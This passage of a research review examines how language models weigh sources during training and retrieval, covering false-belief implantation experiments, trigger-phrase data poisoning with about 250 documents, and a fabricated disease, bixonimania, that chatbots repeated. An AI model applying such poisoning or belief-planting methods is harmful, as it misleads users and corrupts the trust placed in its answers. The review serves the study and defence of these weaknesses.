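When the two groups had equal support, the model preferred each about half the time. As support shifted toward group A, the model preferred that group more often, even for people with no other documents about them. The same happened when all the biographies named a single newspaper and the only clue to a biography's group was whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. When support was nine to one, the preference leveled off after about ten passes through the data.

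The method also changed preferences the model already had. The model stopped preferring newspaper versions to novel versions when other documents supported both equally, and it came to prefer the novel versions when they had nine times as much support. Agreement with other documents can therefore override style, at least during fine-tuning. The researchers could not afford to test whether pretraining creates the original preference in the same way.

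Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They labelled statements that matched the rest of the training data with one random string and statements that contradicted it with another. Later the model learned more from new statements with the first label, although it had no other evidence about them. The effect was small. It first appeared in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. On one test, a label the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

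In both studies, a source counts as reliable if its claims match other text. Peer review could improve a source's record by this standard, but so could repeating what everyone else says. A model might learn to favour theses because their literature reviews agree with the rest of the corpus, and that preference could then extend to the theses' original findings, even when their methods are weak.

### When the errors agree with each other

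Agreement is a good guide to the truth only if mistakes differ from one another. Krestnikov tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong answers).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favored correct solutions. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

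Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% for the false rule. Swapping names consistently in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan", also left the models with no preference for the original. The models did slightly prefer the correct answers to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov does not know why.

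Comparing the correct answer with only the one wrong answer in the training text would have given 77.6% for random errors instead of 59.0%, because the model spread its remaining probability over wrong answers that this comparison leaves out. Comparing a research claim with only one version of a rival view could exaggerate a model's preference for the claim in the same way.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and arithmetic is very different from social science. Still, the result suggests that when students misread an experiment in different ways in their literature reviews, their errors may partly cancel out. Training may not favor the correct account if they all take the same misreading from a popular textbook.

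A false claim also has to fit what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3.3 rated each of 24 false claims before they trained it on them. These initial ratings explained about 60% of the variation in how well the model adopted the claims. A model will rarely rate claims about a disputed field as very unlikely, so its earlier training is probably only a small obstacle to adopting them.

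### Labelling a document as false

Slocum and colleagues opened every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and existed to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. These notices weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warning, so they could understand it and still learn the claim.

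The researchers did stop the model from learning the false facts by training it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the facts were true, then removing the instruction for the test. The same instruction was less effective in ordinary documents.

Beliefs learned from training documents are also hard to correct by argument. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and asking it to reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that such beliefs hold up better when challenged than beliefs that depend on a prompt. The false beliefs also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English.

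A sentence in a thesis such as "later studies dispute this finding" is milder than a notice that a whole document is false, and it usually comes directly after the claim. Nobody appears to have tested whether models retain such mild caveats.

Retractions offer some indirect evidence. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Without web access, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. When they answered correctly, they often gave wrong reasons. Some retractions may have come too late for the training data, and "not retracted" is a sensible default because few articles are retracted. But these cases were well known, and the models had apparently not connected most of the articles with news of their retraction.

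### Do hedges survive?

A model may be more likely to retain a qualification when it is part of the claim's own wording. The clearest evidence comes from *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

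The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected versions and one after the neutral text. It often repeated the story without reproducing the number. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

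They then varied the number and the wording separately.

| Passages in training | Answers that mention arson arrests |
|---|---|
| "Arrests for arson", 183 people | 66.7% |
| "Arrests for arson", 24 people | 58.3% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires, 183 people | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires, 24 people | 0% |

The wording determined the model's account of the event. After training on the careful wording with the correct number, the model often kept the qualification, describing 24 people as charged over fires they had allegedly lit. This suggests that hedges can survive training, although the experiment covers only one event and one model, and every careful passage contained the same qualification.

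Literature reviews rarely all describe a finding in the same way. An article might report that labels "reduced intended sharing in an online survey". Some reviews would repeat this in full, and others would shorten it to "labels reduce sharing". Models tend to learn the more common version, so they could learn the short one even if every student who wrote it knew that the study measured only intentions in an online survey.

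Models may also drop uncertainty when they answer. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that models gave highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. Asking them to express doubt only partly solved the problem. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), models responded inconsistently to words of confidence. Adding "certainly" to statements made two models less overconfident. Neither study traced a hedge from a training document to an answer, so a confident answer doesn't prove that the hedge was lost in training.

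A model that has learned a falsehood can be retrained to give the right answer and still be unable to use it well. Tian and Rizoiu taught small models false capital cities instead of the true ones, then trained them on the correct capitals. The models chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in a game that required using this knowledge, they scored 10.8%, about the same as guessing, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4%. Performance suffered much less when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would in most real corpora. Models trained on this mix scored 88.8% in the game before the correction and 82.7% after it, and they did not do consistently worse than models that had never learned the false capitals.

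### Literature reviews and real agreement

A thesis describes other people's findings at length. In the invented label studies from earlier, the journal articles averaged an effect of 0.35 and the doctoral thesis found 0.10. The thesis would state its own result in a few places, but its literature review would describe the journal articles, and so would the literature reviews of other theses on labels. Two hundred such theses would add 200 accounts of the published effect to the corpus, but only one or two accounts of each student's own result.

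Adding theses to a corpus could therefore push a model towards the inflated estimates in journals, even though the theses' own estimates are smaller. This would not happen if many students tested the same question and all found that labels make little difference, because that claim would then become common too. No one seems to have published figures on how often theses restate findings or how much that repetition affects a model.

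When thousands of reviews repeat a claim, it is often because the claim is right. Students and supervisors read the evidence, and some check it critically, so frequent claims are generally more likely to be true than rare ones. A model would learn much less if the frequency of claims had no effect on its training.

The number of reviews does not show how many times anyone tested the claim. Suppose the odds that labels work start out even, and each independent experiment in their favour doubles those odds.

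- **Ten independent experiments:** the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.
- **One experiment:** the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

A thousand theses could say "research shows that labels work" whether the claim rests on one study or ten. Reviews of ten experiments would usually describe several of them, though, and a capable model might pick up on this difference. None of the experiments above tested whether models discount claims that all go back to one study. Krestnikov's models did not give less weight to wrong answers that shared a single source, but they were small and had no citations to learn from.

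The objection is stronger for settled facts than for contested claims. If nearly every review in a corpus repeats one side of a dispute, that may be because that side's main study came first, was free to read or appeared in a standard textbook.

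## How does a model weigh sources that it reads while answering?

When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the pages it finds may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The answer depends on which pages the search tool can open and how the model handles any contradictions.

### When a page contradicts the training data

A few sentences in a prompt can change an answer that a model otherwise gives consistently. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The material in their example was a set of wrong answers from other AI agents, not a web page, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a search result.

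Facts were easier to override when the model knew little about related ones. The researchers scored each fact by multiplying the model's share of correct answers on the main question by the geometric mean of its shares on about eight related questions. After exposure to another agent's misleading remarks, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. If a model has learned a thesis's finding at all, it probably knows little else about that study, so a single retrieved page might be enough to override the finding.

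Retrieval can also reinforce what a model learned in training. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given conflicting pages tended to follow the one that matched what they had already learned. A model trained on hundreds of literature reviews reporting that warning labels work may therefore repeat that claim when a search returns one page for and one against. A single thesis could influence an answer through both training and search.

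### What a search tool can open

Search tools miss a lot of research because they cannot access it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find journal articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had already led a systematic search that found 102 such articles. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42, and the other four found between 7 and 40.

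The researchers then signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions and repeated the search with two of the tools. Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15. The prompt was the same each time, so lack of access accounted for most of the articles the tools had missed.

AI tools could not always find articles that were free to read. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex could access the site and found eight. Older articles in the magazine *Weather* are online only as scanned images, so a phrase search cannot match their text. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar,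 which searches the full text.

A recent thesis in an open repository avoids most of these problems because it needs no login and a search engine can usually read every page. But an old scanned thesis is as hard to search as an old scanned article, and repositories can also block automated visitors. The Manchester test covered only journal articles, so it doesn't show whether tools use theses instead when they can't get past a paywall. In criminology, Jacques and colleagues found that some "deep research" tools, which run many searches and then write a report, relied mostly on free articles and reports.

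A model can misjudge a document's relevance even after opening it. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles, each tool recognised the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in some depth. But the tools also placed 40% to 79% of the other 84 articles in that group, though these mention the plume only in passing. Theses mention many studies in passing, so a similar tool might treat a sentence in a literature review as a serious discussion of the evidence.

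### What AI search tools cite

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15,942 citations in the answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview gave to mental health questions. The table gives the shares for questions in English.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Government and public health bodies | 22.6% |
| Commercial health sites | 22.6% |
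| Journals, research databases and universities | 21.6% |
| Charities and advocacy groups | 13.3% |
| Non-profit hospitals | 11.6% |
| Wikipedia and similar sites | 3.9% |
| Social media and video | 3.0% |
| News | 0.7% |
| Other | 0.7% |

The mix of cited sources depended heavily on the question. Academic sources made up 56.9% of citations when the question was whether a treatment works. Adding "List your Sources." to the prompt raised their overall share by only 0.8 percentage points. The academic category includes everything on American university websites, so it counts a thesis in a university repository the same as a journal article.

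A criminologist's blog post separates reports from articles, though on a tiny scale. Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in one report that Google's Gemini wrote on measuring stress in police officers:

- **Free peer-reviewed articles:** 39
- **Articles for which Gemini probably had only the abstract:** 10
- **Reports from governments, think tanks and similar groups:** 23
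- **Blogs and company papers:** 5

Institutional reports made up 30% of the total. Wheeler thought many of the peer-reviewed articles were low quality, and hardly any came from major criminology journals. An OpenAI report on gunshot detection linked three times to the personal website of researcher Eric Piza and twice to the National Institute of Justice, the US government's criminal justice research agency.

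Other audits found weak sources among the citations. In *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026), a human reviewer judged only 15 of Perplexity's 68 distinct sources usable, and 14 of the 50 from Consensus, a search tool for research papers. Some came from predatory journals, which charge authors and do little review. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's tools cited Facebook and Reddit alongside academic papers. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), about 16% of the cited pages that the researchers could download were probably AI-generated, and 27.8% of those cited by Microsoft's Copilot. None of these audits gives separate shares for theses or preprints.

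### Which source does a model side with?

Schuster and colleagues tested whether a claim's source affects which of two conflicting claims a model chooses. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, companies and other entities, such as two birth dates for the same person. They put each version in a plain table, so writing style could not affect the result, and attributed it to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They then asked 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) which version was right.

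Their measure compares a model's answer with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

P(A) is version A's share of the probability, as in the belief score defined earlier. Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.70 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as a more typical-looking birth date. The researchers averaged the result over all the pairs.

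All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both government and newspapers to both private people and social media users. The combined ranking followed the same pattern, with government first and newspapers second. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Adding an academic title to a person's name increased that person's weight only slightly in most models.

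The experiment did not include theses, preprints or journals, and it isn't obvious from the results where they would rank. A ministry's report would presumably benefit from the ministry's name. A master's thesis carries the names of both a university and a student, and a model might treat it as coming from either. Xu and colleagues put academic papers in their most credible group of sources, but that was their own classification, not a finding about how models behave.

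### Repeating a claim can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker side an advantage in numbers. They presented a social media claim in three ways, each time against one government table that contradicted it. The shift is the average change in source preference across models.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift (percentage points) | Side the models preferred |
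|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
| In one table that named both users | 6.17 | Government |
| In two tables, both from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

A second person's support made little difference unless the table appeared again, and repeating the table had almost as much effect when the same person did it. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people supporting the claim.

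Search results often contain this kind of repetition. A student's study might appear in a thesis, a preprint and a journal article, and a search could return all three. If the experiment's result also holds for search results, the three documents could outweigh a single government report that describes several independent experiments. However, the tables in the experiment were identical, while real documents would word the finding differently each time.

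Telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with extra training, which they tried on Gemma-3-4B, a small model. They kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and trained the other to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D₁ + 0.8 × D₂.

D₁ is the difference between the original model's answer probabilities and the trained copy's when neither claim is repeated. D₂ is the difference between the original's answer probabilities without repetition and the trained copy's when a claim is repeated. Keeping D₁ small preserves the model's existing preferences, and keeping D₂ small teaches it to answer as if each claim had appeared only once.

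The researchers combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5. Training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the method also worked on source types absent from training.

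Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment. Deleting duplicates is much harder with real documents, which overlap only in part. A system for weighing research would also need to retain separate studies that reached the same result.

### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

A model can rate one source above another when asked and still fail to act on that rating. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which source was more credible in each of 15 comparisons, and checked the answers against how the models had resolved conflicts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference favoured the other source.

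Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a more serious gap. The name is short for Synthetic Media Literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Each document came with a web address or a label showing where it supposedly came from. The models could correctly say which sources were better, and their instructions told them to disregard untrustworthy ones. They then had three tasks:

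1. **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an unreliable document answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, and the model should give the reliable one.
3. **Filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

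The table shows how often five models failed when the unreliable document was unattributed. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of *Britannica*.

| Model | Ignoring | Contradiction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

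OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over the anonymous document when it had both, but it repeated the anonymous document every time that was its only source. Many theses are about a town, school or small group that nobody else has studied, so a thesis may be the only source a search finds. These results suggest that a model would then repeat the thesis's claim even if it rated the source poorly.

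The last three models in the table reason in writing before they answer. This helped them resolve contradictions but did not always keep unreliable material out of their summaries. In one case, Gemini noted that a fan fiction story was creative writing and needed corroboration. It found none, but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that existed only in the story.

Models also did worse when the reliable and unreliable documents looked alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction test with real news articles from Reuters and from unreliable websites, inserting conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% on the invented documents, and Gemini's failure rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. Weak and good theses should be even harder to tell apart, because they look much more alike than fan fiction and encyclopedias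 do. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

Language models appear more likely to accept a false medical claim when it comes from an official-looking source. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave models false medical claims in different settings and checked whether the models accepted them. For neutrally worded prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 prompts overall, in 46.1% of those based on hospital discharge notes and in 8.9% of those based on social media.

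The claims also differed between the two sources. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, which led the study, the researchers added one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding oesophagus, to each real hospital note. They took common health myths from Reddit. Many websites debunk common myths, so the models had probably learned that these were false, whereas an invented recommendation in a particular patient's notes would be new to them. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% therefore reflects both the source and the models' familiarity with the claims. Testing the same claims in both settings would separate the two effects.

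The effects of the prompt's wording are easier to interpret. Presenting a claim as something that many people believe lowered acceptance to 11.9%. Repetition had the opposite effect in the experiments with tables, so a model may resist an open appeal to popularity but still be swayed by seeing the same text twice. By contrast, Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models agreed with false claims more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed them. Reuters says the study covered 20 models, but Mount Sinai says nine. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while the small Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6% of the false claims.

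### When the sources disagree about an open question

These experiments all have a right answer or a clearly better source. On a contested claim, a good answer would usually report the disagreement. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how often models fail to do this. They split an answer into separate claims, check each claim against every retrieved document, and calculate

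conflict score = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims in the answer.

A sentence that describes both sides does not raise the score, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting the whole claim. For example, a page about severe allergies conflicts with "everyone should get vaccinated" but not with "most people should, with some medical exceptions".

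The researchers gave three models 100 questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the claims in the answers conflicted with at least one provided page: 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Prompts that asked for more balance lowered these figures by at most two percentage points, and the strongest such prompt raised Qwen's to 56%. A chatbot could therefore find an article reporting that warning labels work and a thesis reporting that they make no difference, but give its user only one of these findings.

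## Can a few preprints change what chatbots say?

A chatbot can report a disagreement only if it has access to one. In the spring of 2024, several chatbots described an eye condition called bixonimania. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had just made it up, so the chatbots could have found no page that disputed it. The dates don't quite fit the common news account, in which two fake preprints fooled the major chatbots.

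### An invented eye condition

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to give weight to both. She also spread the disease's name across several sites. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints. The disease's name alone should have made a doctor suspicious, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

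The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids and a program that detects it with 92% accuracy. It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy, and its results section includes the remark that "this entire paper is made up". The abstract puts blue light at 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, but contains no other obvious clue, so a search tool that read only the abstract would have had little evidence that the paper was fake. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), is supposedly by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, and the lead author's name roughly means "lying loser".

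| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | A Medium post introduces the name |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April 2024 | The AI search engine Perplexity says how common the condition is |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the medical journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
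| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Chris Stokel-Walker reports the experiment in *Nature* |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

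The *Cureus* article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), reported a real study. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of the problem linked to blue light, so a peer-reviewed article used an invented disease to help explain a real correlation. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, but she doesn't describe a test of this.

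### Training or web search?

Copilot's first known answer about bixonimania came 13 days before the first preprint went online, according to the date in Kumar (2026), *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* places Gemini's answer on the same day. If these dates are right, neither answer could have come from the preprints. The most likely source is a blog post.

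Perplexity's answer is better evidence that a preprint had an effect. In *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, Heilig dates the answer to 27 April, the day after the first preprint appeared, and both the answer and the preprint's abstract give a figure of one in 90,000. The match is not conclusive, because the first Medium post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and may also have included the figure.

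Pretraining can hardly explain answers that came so quickly. Osmanovic Thunström stresses the role of Common Crawl, but a developer needs months to turn a web archive into a finished model. The training data for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in April 2024, ended in December 2023, before the name existed. The chatbots therefore probably got the name from a web search or from the user's question.

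The second possibility is that a chatbot will go along with any plausible disease name a user gives it. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. Researchers could measure this effect by asking about a second invented disease that they had never posted anywhere, but the published accounts mention no such control. Unless the question mentioned blue light, Gemini probably did find a page about bixonimania, because the connection to blue light would be hard to guess from the name alone.

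The documents stayed online for about two years, so training could have contributed to later answers. But those answers changed in ways that suggest web search. *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT said the condition was probably made up, then changed its answer. La Nación (2026) quotes more cautious answers from Copilot, which said that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and from Perplexity, which called it an emerging term. After *Nature*'s report, many chatbots started saying the disease was fictional. Kumar thinks the companies updated their databases. A chatbot that searches the web could have made the same correction without an update, by finding the *Nature* article.

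An open model would allow a cleaner test, though nobody seems to have reported trying one. The Allen Institute's crawler was still collecting PDFs for Olmo 3 in December 2024, when both preprints and the *Cureus* article were online. Anyone could search the published training data for "bixonimania" and then ask the model about it with no web access. If the word is in the data but the model's answers show no knowledge of the disease, a handful of documents was too few.

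### Claims with no rival text

In April 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could return only pages by Osmanovic Thunström's team. All of them described the disease as real, even if the small print indicated that it was made up. There were no articles denying that the disease existed because nobody else had heard of it. Researchers who study search engines call a subject with so little reliable material a data void.

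Her own conversations with chatbots show how much competing text matters. When she described pink eyelids without naming a disease, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which have huge medical literatures. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. The few documents that determined answers about the name had much less influence on answers about symptoms.

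Four new documents would make up 0.2% of a field that already had 2,000 papers. One of the four could still come first in a search if its title closely matched the question, but the search would probably return other papers as well. Contrary evidence appears to make models more cautious. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models with search tools were better at declining to answer when the retrieved material included negative evidence.

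The bixonimania case therefore has little bearing on broad questions, such as whether misinformation changes votes, but it is more relevant to narrow questions within the same field. Suppose a master's student coins the term "label fatigue" for people who stop noticing warning labels, and posts a thesis and a preprint about it. A chatbot asked about label fatigue might find nothing else, and would probably describe it as an established effect. The student would not have deceived anyone, and the finding might be true, but the answer would rest on one project.

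### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Bixonimania was an informal demonstration. Controlled experiments with planted documents give a better idea of what a small number can do.

The best-known result came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The added documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

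A bigger corpus may still dilute false documents about a contested claim, even if it doesn't dilute those built around a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase is an extreme case because hardly any ordinary document contains it, so the rest of the corpus never teaches the model to respond to it differently, however large the corpus gets. For a contested claim, a corpus 20 times as large should contain roughly 20 times as many documents on the other side.

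| Documents in the corpus (all figures invented) | Smaller corpus | Corpus 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 |
| Rival documents for a trigger phrase | 0 | 0 |
| **Planted share for the trigger phrase** | **100%** | **100%** |
| Rival documents for a contested claim | 500 | 10,000 |
| **Planted share for the contested claim** | **33%** | **2.4%** |

In Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors, models usually preferred the majority version. If this holds for research claims, 250 documents would influence a contested claim less as the corpus grew, though the same number would still work for a trigger phrase. This is an inference from two very different experiments. A direct test would plant the same number of documents about a real dispute in corpora of several sizes.

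Some experiments have changed what models say about ordinary facts without using a trigger phrase. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on text that favoured one side of a comparison, such as one product over its competitor. The models still favoured that side after post-training had turned them into chatbots. The planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, about 600 times the share in the trigger experiment. A smaller share might also have worked, but the researchers tested smaller shares only when trying to make models produce gibberish.

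The medical experiment by Alber and colleagues used a much smaller share. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, spread over roughly 2,000 articles, and the model still gave more harmful responses. The plentiful accurate text about vaccines did not fully protect it. The increase in harmful responses was modest, though, and does not mean that the model usually gave the false answer.

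All of these doses are far larger than two preprints and two blog posts. In the earlier experiment with 40 false facts, one document per fact rarely made the model believe it. That experiment gave a finished model extra training, which should have a stronger effect than scattering the documents through trillions of tokens. So a few preprints probably won't change a large model's beliefs through pretraining unless other people repeat the claim, as Banchhor and colleagues did.

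### How models treat retracted papers

A journal retracts an article when its editors no longer stand behind it, and a preprint server can withdraw a paper for similar reasons. Models' answers often don't seem to reflect these decisions. Thelwall, who also worked on the test of 161 retracted articles described earlier, ran a study with different colleagues in 2025 using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They chose 217 widely discussed articles that were retracted or otherwise in serious doubt, and asked the model to assess the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores.

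The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. Some of those may have been correct, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism, missing ethical approval or problems with authorship. The lack of warnings is more worrying than these answers, since someone who asks for an assessment of a paper would want to know that the journal had retracted it.

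Search tools could avoid this problem by checking a list of retractions, but many didn't. A team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* put questions based on the same papers to four tools that researchers use to find and summarise studies.

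| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Elicit | 5 |

None of the tools noted the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and it cited only five of the papers when the magazine repeated the test in August. These are small tests of old versions, but Consensus's improvement shows that a company can fix much of the problem in a search tool within months, without retraining a model.

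### Why withdrawal does not reach a trained model

Withdrawing a preprint has no effect on the parameters of a model that has already trained on the text. *SourceBench* (2026) makes the same point about websites that correct themselves after pretraining. Training on a document slightly adjusts a vast number of parameters, which millions of other documents adjust too, so a developer can't isolate and delete the effect of one preprint. The sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less computation and train a model to stop producing particular information, but others have often recovered the information that was supposedly removed.

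A new model may still be trained on the document even after it is withdrawn. Web archives keep old copies, and Common Crawl keeps its past crawls, which developers often combine. The bixonimania preprints also carried a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute them. To exclude withdrawn papers, a developer would have to find every copy in the corpus, including those with slightly different titles or formatting.

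The notices are poor training material. The server's statement on the second preprint refers to "fabricated and non-authentic content" but doesn't say outright that the disease doesn't exist. The *Cureus* notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision. The notice is 53 words long, while the article has more than 2,000. It doesn't contain the word "bixonimania", so a model trained on both documents would have to infer which disease the notice meant.

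Bixonimania will probably be an exception. Newspapers and magazines in several countries have explained that the disease is fake, and it has a Wikipedia page, so future models will train on far more text debunking it than presenting it as real. Most retracted papers get no such coverage. An error in a master's thesis may not even get a notice, because nobody outside the university is likely to check it.

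## What do models say about misinformation research, and does it match the evidence?

Bixonimania was easy to judge once people learned that the disease didn't exist. Misinformation research is a harder test for a chatbot because its specialists have read much the same studies and still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Nature* published an article on each side in its 6 June 2024 issue. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argued that most people see little misinformation and that commentators exaggerate its effects. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) called the fight against it urgent.

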